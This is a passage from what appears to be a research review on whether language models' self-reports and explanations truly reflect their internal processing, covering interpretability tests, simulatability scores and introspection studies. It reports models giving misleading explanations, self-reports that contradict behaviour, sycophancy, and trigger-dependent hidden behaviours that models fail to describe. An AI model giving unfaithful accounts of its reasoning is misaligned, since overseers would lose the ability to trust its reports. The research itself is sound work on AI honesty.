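Each model uses several circles at different frequencies. When the researchers deleted all but one from Model A, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles left, it got 91.4%, because one circle can work at values of a − b where another fails. Model B still got 100% with three. When the researchers isolated single circles in Model A, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

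Someone who saw only the chosen answers would have learned none of this, and interpreting the scores still required knowing which two algorithms to compare. The networks also used more than two algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, with some apparent hybrids in between. Only about a third of their one-layer networks had clearly circular representations.

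### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both kinds of network follow a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem is an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number is between 0 and 90. If it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

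This can't work exactly for 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something similar with looser clues. At each frequency, a neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and the group includes the right answer. Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently, so a wrong answer that fits one clue usually doesn't fit another.

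They prove that a few clues are enough. If the frequencies are random, the modulus is n and the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, where m is the highest possible score. For n = 59, a 90% probability and δ = 0.1, five frequencies suffice. Earlier studies of trained networks had found between three and seven.

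The experiments support the account fairly well. Over a wide range of training settings, McCracken and colleagues could replace the first layer's neurons with simple fitted waves without hurting accuracy. With a modulus of 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to use frequencies for which the exact theorem works. In deeper transformers, later layers needed another kind of wave in addition to the simple ones.

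This moves the disagreement between Clock and Pizza down a level, to how each implements the algorithm, but does not by itself remove it. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which one programmer may implement with a linked list and another with a queue. They say that very different Clock or Pizza circuits can compute the features their template needs. So "I narrow down the answer using several frequencies" would be a coarse but true report from either model, while "I multiply the coordinates of the two inputs" would still be false of Model A.

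Another paper with some of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), challenges the lower level too. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' models and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both models, the signals entering these neurons formed the same filled disc of midpoints, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

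Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each type and compared where the neurons respond most strongly. On their measure of distance, the supposed Clock and Pizza types were only 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 away from a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of blended. That network forms a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions, so its first layer does differ, but they see it as another route through the same overall calculation.

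Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues may overstate how alike the Clock and Pizza types are. When they applied the older nudging test to their own networks, the two types differed by 0.78, a gap they label very strong, although the test could not classify every network correctly. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks carry a multiplied term. The two types most likely differ in degree, with attention adding a little multiplication to what is mostly a Pizza.

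If so, "I add the angles by multiplying" would also be largely false of Model B, even though researchers had labelled that network a Clock. The researchers found this out by examining the parts that the description names, not by discussing levels of description.

### A description that fits everything

To test whether a network has a part like B₁, as the criterion requires, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to B₁, but with a flexible enough mapping they can find B₁ in any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly weak conditions some mapping matches any network to any algorithm. They also trained such mappings on untrained language models with random weights, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The models couldn't do the task, yet they matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of the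 interventions.

Geiger and colleagues accept that such a match counts as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense. By that standard, even the rival circuit implements the three-step procedure, if "changing B₁" can mean rewriting the rules of several parts at once. But they doubt that such matches explain much, because a contrived mapping gives little reason to expect the algorithm to predict what the system does with new kinds of input. The same reply seems right for self-reports, because people like the doctor with the puzzling patient need self-reports for new cases.

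Many researchers therefore allow only simple, linear mappings, but these can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly picks "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. However, a linear mapping can blend this idle neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Copying the blended value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then pushes the verb towards "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. The researchers also found such spurious features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a description to be true.

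### Comparing two models without interpreting either

It may be easier to tell whether two models work the same way than to explain how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, approximates this condition.

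1. Make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. The variants should still work the same way as the original.
2. Measure how far apart two models' internal representations are, by checking how well a linear transformation turns each into the other.
3. Check whether a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. Repeat this n times in each direction, and count the number of times s that the variant is at least as close.

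The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the two models work the same way, the variant should win about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If the variant always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on models whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting. They built 100 transformers for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of models with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one non-sorting procedure averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflected broader similarities between procedures.

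Sun and Toneva then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the Mary and John task. Earlier work had found different circuits for this task in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A couple of cross-family pairs scored unexpectedly high, and they are unsure why.

A high score doesn't identify the shared procedure. The level of the comparison also depends on which components the researcher alters in the first stage. Sun and Toneva prove that some such choice is unavoidable. If the comparison may use any level, any two models with the same outputs count as equivalent, since "the input goes in and the output comes out" describes both. Once the researcher fixes a level, two models with identical outputs can still differ in mechanism, which answers the objection about levels.

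The method might eventually help check self-reports. A researcher could build models that follow the reported procedure and see whether the reporting model is congruent with them. The researcher wouldn't need to interpret the reporting model first, but the report would have to be precise enough to build from.

### What "I weighed price most" claims

Most self-reports are too imprecise to be called mechanistically wrong. Before it can be judged wrong in this way, a self-report must specify which internal quantities the model computed, which later steps used them, and which inputs the report covers. It must also tie those quantities closely enough to the model that a researcher couldn't find them in just any network.

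Suppose a model chooses between two washing machines and reports, "I weighed price most." Each machine has a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for price and another for quietness, and higher is better. Three programs could make the choice:

- The totals program multiplies each machine's price score by 11, adds its quietness score, and picks the higher total.
- The differences program subtracts one machine's scores from the other's, multiplies the price difference by 11, adds the quietness difference, and checks whether the result is positive or negative.
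- The price-first program compares the prices, and looks at quietness only if they tie.

All three always make the same choice, because a quietness difference of at most 10 can never outweigh a price difference of 1. If "I weighed price most" means only that price has the most influence on the choice, it is true of all three and doesn't describe the mechanism. Atkinson and colleagues used this meaning when they compared a model's stated weights with its choices.

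If "weighed" means that the program combined price with quietness and gave price more weight, the report "I weighed price most" is true of the totals and differences programs. It is false of the price-first program, which never combines the two scores. The report is coarse because it leaves open whether the program scored each machine separately. Adding "I gave each machine a total" would make a further claim, which is false of the differences program.

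An intervention can distinguish the price-first program from the other two. Let machine A score 6 for price and 2 for quietness, and machine B score 5 and 9. All three programs pick A, and the totals are 68 and 64. Now suppose an experimenter changes B's stored quietness score to 15. B's total rises to 70, so the totals program switches to B. The differences program gets 11 − 13 = −2 and switches too. The price-first program still picks A, because it ignores quietness when the prices differ. No quietness score from 0 to 10 would have revealed this difference, so the experimenter has to use a value that no real input produces or look for a step that combines the two scores.

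A language model's report that "I weighed price most" could have any of these meanings. A user could ask whether quietness counted even when the prices differed. If the model answers yes, researchers with access to its activations have a specific claim to test.

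## What scores based on prediction measure

Researchers use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well someone who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to altered questions. For example, if a model explains why it picked one washing machine over another, users can check whether the explanation helps them predict what it will pick next, even though most of them can't look at its activations.

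*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the idea to explanations that models write in their own words. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and if it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. In a similar case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork, but then answered that it is not hard to find pork belly there.

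Chen and colleagues measured how often readers correctly predicted a model's answers from its explanation, excluding questions the explanation had no bearing on. Readers were right about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with two possible answers. Their accuracy did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. The 80% is hard to interpret because readers might have guessed many of those answers without any explanation.

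### Counting the errors that an explanation removes

Mayne, Kang and colleagues dealt with this problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by having each predictor guess twice.

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it reads a patient's details and decides whether the patient has heart disease.
2. The researchers choose a similar question, such as one about a patient of a different age.
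3. Another model, the predictor, sees both questions and the first model's answer, but not the explanation. It guesses how the first model will answer the new question.
4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers mark both guesses.

Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain or NSG, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

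NSG is the share of the predictors' initial errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. When predictors saw the explanations from Qwen 3 32B, an open model, their accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%. The explanations removed about 10.3 of the 28.8 percentage points of error, for an NSG of 35.6%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, 0% would mean no net benefit, and a negative value would mean that the explanations made predictions worse overall.

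The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five predictors. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven public datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who quit, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, the new question in each pair came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two features.

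Every model's explanations improved predictions on average, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Averaged over the models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (an NSG of −30.4%).

Depending on the model, Mayne and colleagues labelled 5 to 15% of explanations "highly misleading" in the paper and egregiously unfaithful in their summary. An explanation gets either label if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it, so "unfaithful" here means behaviourally inaccurate. Some predictors may also have guessed wrong before reading the explanation, in which case it failed to correct them but didn't mislead them.

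Some of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' own biases. When the first model's answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Stronger predictors gained less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%. The same explanations would therefore get different scores with different predictors.

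### Explanations borrowed from another model

To test whether any sensible explanation would help the predictors, regardless of who wrote it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The replacements helped nearly as much. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5, and by similar amounts for the others. So roughly nine-tenths of the gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself.

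*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes the remaining two to four points as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. This seems too strong, because the other model was explaining its own decision and nobody had shown it how the first model behaves on other questions. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Sonnet stressed several things, including her low pay and junior position. When the researchers increased her time at the company and her level of education, the two models disagreed. All five predictors got this right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

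A model with a good behavioural self-model would have this advantage without having to observe any of its own processing. It might know, for instance, that it tends to give weight to time at the company. Mayne and colleagues accept in their summary that models may have learnt such facts about themselves in training.

### People do worse than machines

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people as well as models. They used yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Language models wrote some of the altered questions. Hong and Roth based the rest on pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. They changed "all birds" to "some birds" or "a car" to "a sports car", added a relevant fact, or reversed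 something the question took for granted.

Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model acting as predictor by about 30 percentage points, and that of a stronger one by about 15. The 28 human participants, who were predicting GPT-4, guessed right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. With only about 700 guesses in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a large rise in confidence with so little gain in accuracy would be a problem if it also happens outside the study.

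The participants' comments suggest that people did well when the explanation gave a rule that applied to the new question, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that turned out not to matter. One participant noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth's model predictors tended to repeat GPT-4's original answer, the opposite of the tendency in the NSG study. As in that study, explanations helped to correct the tendency. When the original answer was wrong and a language model had written the new question, explanations reduced the repetition by 20 to 30 points.

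### When questionnaires predict behaviour

Some self-reports describe a general tendency instead of explaining one answer. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to 11 models and compared the replies with what the models did in four tasks. The tasks were a card game about risk and tests of sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

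One questionnaire measured the Big Five, broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The other followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, from social psychology, and asked about the specific behaviour in the task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. The researchers ran each model through the procedure under 54 combinations of settings and calculated the correlation between its replies and its behaviour.

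The Big Five predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 in the first three tasks. The specific questions did much better, provided that the model answered them in the same conversation as the task:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

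For sycophancy, the correlation vanished when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly stable across conversations, but their behaviour wasn't. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour. The answers predicted what a model would do because it could still see them during the task. Across all tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation when the conversations were separate.

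In the implicit bias results, a model gave more stereotyped answers when it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. In separate conversations, this negative correlation is even stronger than the positive one for honesty. Someone who knew about the reversal could therefore use a misleading report to predict the behaviour quite well, by expecting the opposite.

Language models' self-reports can fail to match their behaviour even when the questions are written for models, rather than taken from questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used questions built around the ways in which language models differ, and compared the models' answers with 2,500 samples of their behaviour. The two matched only on how wordy the models are.

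The studies found that self-reports carry some information about behaviour, but how much depends heavily on the subject, the reader, the altered question and the rest of the conversation. None of them tested whether the reports describe the process behind the behaviour. Hong and Roth say that an explanation can improve predictions even if the model made it up afterwards.

### Two explanations with the same score

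Suppose a program predicts whether employees will quit. It looks for three warning signs: overtime, a recent start date and low pay. It counts the signs, stores the count, and answers "leave" if the count is two or more. It has just answered "leave" for a well-paid employee who joined recently and works overtime. Here are two explanations it might print:

- "I count the warning signs and answer 'leave' if there are at least two."
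- "I check overtime first. If she works overtime, one of the other signs is enough. If she doesn't, I need both."

The explanation about counting is true, but the one about overtime is false, even though it gives the right answer for every possible employee. The program has no such first check.

Now calculate the NSG. Six other kinds of employee differ from this one in one or two features, and the program answers "leave" for three of them and "stay" for three. A predictor that sees no explanation and just repeats "leave" gets three out of six. With either explanation it can get all six, so for both

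NSG = (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.

A real predictor might find one explanation easier to follow than the other, but then the difference in score would measure clarity rather than truth. Black-box tests in general have this problem, and subtracting a baseline doesn't remove it. A manager who believed the false explanation would predict the program perfectly and still be wrong to think that it treats overtime differently from the other signs. Someone with access to the program could show this by changing the stored count, which the false explanation doesn't mention, from 2 to 1. The answer would then change to "stay".

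An explanation can score well without giving a rule that fits the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting never shows what the system relied on.

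Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict how small classifiers would label texts, for instance by the profession of the person in a biography. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% after seeing only the task and the names of the labels, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Giving them explanations then changed their predictions very little.

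Researchers can try to block this shortcut by replacing "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that the predictor has to learn what the label means. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. The best-scoring explanations just paired Class 0 with the word "surgeon", which does not explain how the classifier recognises surgeons.

Instructing the predictor to predict the other model's behaviour, rather than answer the question itself, may not help. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which uses NSG, includes this instruction, but when Poché and colleagues told their predictors to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell.

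These limits matter more once developers train models to get high scores. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that helped a predictor guess their answers. In one version, they added a cue to the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The predictor read the model's reasoning and guessed what the model would have answered without the cue. If the reasoning misled the predictor, the model rewrote it to admit the cue's influence and was then trained on the new version.

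This training raised a score for detecting the cue's influence by about 35 points. The score counts false alarms as well as missed cases, so a model couldn't do well by always saying the professor had influenced the answer. On more general altered questions the improvement was only about two points, and the training didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer. Detecting a model's deference to professors is useful, but both explanations of the employee program would earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the true one.

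### Is prediction all that users need?

A gain in prediction is a form of self-consistency, since it shows that the explanation of one answer fits the model's answer to another question. Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism of earlier tests therefore applies to it. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, they call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic accuracy, because the parts of a model that produce its answers and the parts that produce its explanations might share no parameters and still give outputs that agree. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave different results.

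One reply is that most users don't need anything more. The manager wants to know which employees the program will flag, and she can learn this from either explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly say in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that, for practical purposes, an explanation should let an outside observer reproduce the model's prediction. They also point out that a few sentences can't fully describe a computation spread across a whole network, so an explanation that omits an influence may be incomplete without being false.

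The reply is right about ordinary cases that resemble the ones in the test. It is less convincing for unfamiliar cases, such as the doctor's puzzling patient, where people most need explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the NSG of Qwen3-32B's explanations fell steadily as the new cases differed from the original in more features. The paper also warns that NSG is an average, which may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

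### What a wrong prediction shows

Wrong predictions can reveal more about the process than correct ones. If a report describes every step of a process correctly, anyone who works through those steps for a new input will get the output that the system would give, or the right probabilities if the system is partly random. So if a report implies the wrong output, at least one step in it is false or missing.

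*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* draws a similar conclusion from the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The clock machines refute this assumption, since they make the same predictions by different processes. But the conclusion still follows, because it requires only that the same process gives the same predictions.

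A low average score is weaker evidence, because the predictor may have failed to work out what the report implies. Chen and colleagues note that a complete list of a model's weights would describe it perfectly but be almost useless to a human reader. The predictor may also lack a fact that the model relies on. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing how much each weighs. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor would also need the model's estimate of the bill's weight.

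Models can also be inconsistent. Qwen3-32B sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so even a predictor that always knew its most likely answer would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%. Before attributing a wrong prediction to the report, a tester should check that the prediction follows from the report and that the model gives the same answer when asked again.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a moral dilemma given to GPT-5.2 in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. If that wasn't a chance variation, GPT-5.2 can't have based its first choice on the principle alone, though the swap doesn't show how the pedestrians'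 gender affected the decision.

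## How a model can describe itself accurately without observing its own processing

A model can arrive at a correct report of its behaviour in several ways, most of which don't require it to observe its own processing. Suppose a model that helps people choose flats says, correctly, that it usually recommends the cheaper one. It may be repeating what anyone would guess about such a model. It may work out which flat it would recommend and notice that this is the cheaper one. The training that made it favour cheap flats may also have taught it to call itself thrifty. Or the report may depend on the internal state that makes price affect its recommendations. The report is the same in each case, but only some of these processes would update it if the model changed.

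### Outside knowledge

A model can answer a question about itself from general knowledge, producing the most plausible description based on what it has learned about people, chatbots or the task. This description is accurate only as long as the model behaves as an informed outsider would expect.

Psychologists have also studied this route in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they usually apply a plausible theory of what causes such behaviour. In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. Such pairs raised the rate at which students gave the expected word (here Tide) from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that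 they liked the box. In another study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

These mistakes show that the explanations were unreliable, but not where the explanations came from. To find out, Nisbett and Bellows added a control group of observers. The researchers gave other women a folder about an applicant for a counselling job and varied five things: whether the folder described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each of the five things had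 influenced each rating. The observers saw no folder and answered questions such as how much someone's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

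The readers were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers guessed just as accurately, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who know the general situation.

The study has weaknesses. Each correlation compares only five averages, and each woman read only one version of the folder, so nobody could check whether she knew what had influenced her in particular. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that agreement between subjects and observers is a confounded test of whether people lack access to their own processes. That seems right, since observers may have learned what sways people partly by noticing what sways themselves. But anyone who claims that a report shows self-observation still needs to meet Nisbett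 and Wilson's standard, because if outsiders do equally well, the report alone gives no reason to believe the speaker did anything more than they did.

Language models have read a great deal about people and other language models, so they are well equipped to guess how they themselves behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that their self-descriptions are generic. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, human raters and a judge model agreed fairly well about how guarded each model was (a correlation of 0.63), but the models' own ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings.

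A model can sometimes work out an accurate description of itself from the input alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examined a test in which models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models, so success on the test was weak evidence that the models could read their activations. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always guessing the most common label.

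Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use the comparison with outsiders to define introspection. They require privileged access, meaning that the process must give more reliable information about an internal state than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. They reject a looser definition by Comşa and Shanahan, on which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She can correctly report a fever, and her report depends on her temperature, so it meets the looser definition. But anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer, so her access is not privileged.

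Researchers tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Four models from the GPT and Gemini families wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. None of their judgements beat chance, and they were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

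Temperature is a hard test of whether a model can observe its own processing, because it acts on the probabilities after the network has calculated them. A model's only evidence of its temperature is the text it has already written, which outsiders can read too. The result shows that models guess in this case, but it is weak evidence about whether they can observe states that arise inside the network.

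### Self-simulation

A model can also predict its own behaviour by carrying out most of it. Given a question about some property of its answer in a described situation, the model computes the answer as it usually would, then extracts that property and reports it instead of the answer.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation for an ability they had trained into several models. They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right reply is "u". They also asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

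Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on 30,000 questions about the models' own behaviour, drawn from six datasets, and tested them on six others. Before training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To check whether outside knowledge could explain this, they trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, though more capable, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time after training on the same number of examples. GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

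Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. This would be surprising if the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour.

How well the models predict their own uncertainty is further evidence. Suppose a model asked for an animal would write "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked for the second letter of the animal it would write, it should answer "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so they didn't teach these proportions. But in a test with animal names, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7,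 while another model trained on the same facts about Llama still had an error of 21.3.

Self-simulation would explain all of these results, although Binder and colleagues didn't look inside the models to confirm it. It would also explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. These depend on many forward passes, and the model had to reply after one. Self-simulation doesn't always give an advantage even on short answers. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would give in to challenges such as "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5%.

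Later work has reproduced the ability in newer models. *Strangers to Themselves* used similar training on four of them, and their accuracy on new kinds of behaviour rose in all four cases, from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, for example. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, without special training, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to predict how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it in writing. Its predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than were the answers it gave when told to decide at once.

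Some of this may reflect resemblance between models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another 2025 study, in which Song and others compared what 21 models stated about language with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences in question. They concluded that the match came from overall similarity between models rather than privileged access. A close relative of Llama might therefore have predicted Llama much better than GPT-4o did. Training can also change the behaviour a model is meant to predict. In a test on biased decisions in *Strangers to Themselves*, a model's self-reports improved after training, but so did predictions based on the average behaviour of other models, because the training had made the model more typical.

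Self-simulation shows what a model would answer, but not how it computes the answer. The table machine from the clock example could look up 8 + 6, find 2, and report that its answer would be even. The angle machine could get 2 by rotation and report the same. The report would change if an engineer changed the machine's answers, but not if the engineer only replaced the table with angles. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accordingly says that self-simulation involves privileged access but isn't second-order, meaning that it doesn't require the model to represent its own computation.

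The privileged access is less impressive if an outsider can run the model. Binder and colleagues admit that anyone could find out what a model would do in a situation by putting it in that situation. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are very bad at estimating what they would have decided in different circumstances, but can get the right answer by sending the altered question to a fresh copy of themselves, which is the same method an outsider would use.

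### Stored self-knowledge

Training can teach a model a behaviour and a description of it at the same time. When later asked about the behaviour, the model gives the description, much as it answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The description will be wrong if something changes the behaviour but not the description.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. Lindsey recounts that a model which had learned to make risky choices described its attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking" when asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes another model, which had learned to write code with security flaws, as saying "The code I write is insecure".

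Lindsey thinks these models must have used privileged access to their own internals. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, allow for a simpler explanation: the training that made the model risk-seeking also made it inclined to call itself risk-seeking. The behaviour doesn't rule this out, because the choices and the description could be separate effects of the same examples, with neither used to produce the other.

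Work on the mechanism makes the simpler explanation more plausible. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights, a single "rank-1" adapter, was enough to produce accurate self-descriptions of this kind. Adding one fixed pattern to the activations also produced the full effect. A pattern that stands for something like "risk" could push the model towards the riskier lottery in one conversation and towards the word "risk-seeking" in another. Lindsey takes a similar result as a sign of introspection, because the model describes itself correctly even when it has learned only the added pattern. But the result fits both explanations, since the pattern is present both when the model chooses and when it describes itself.

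If a constant push produces both effects, the self-description should get worse when the push isn't constant. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did describe their learned behaviour less well when it appeared only after a particular trigger in the input. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to discover hidden behaviour by asking models about it.

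Plunkett and colleagues wanted reports that were harder to get right by accident. They devised the test that Atkinson and colleagues later reused, in which a model learns to choose for invented characters with hidden preferences. Each of the 100 characters had one kind of decision to make (Macbeth was choosing a flat) and always picked the option with the higher total

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

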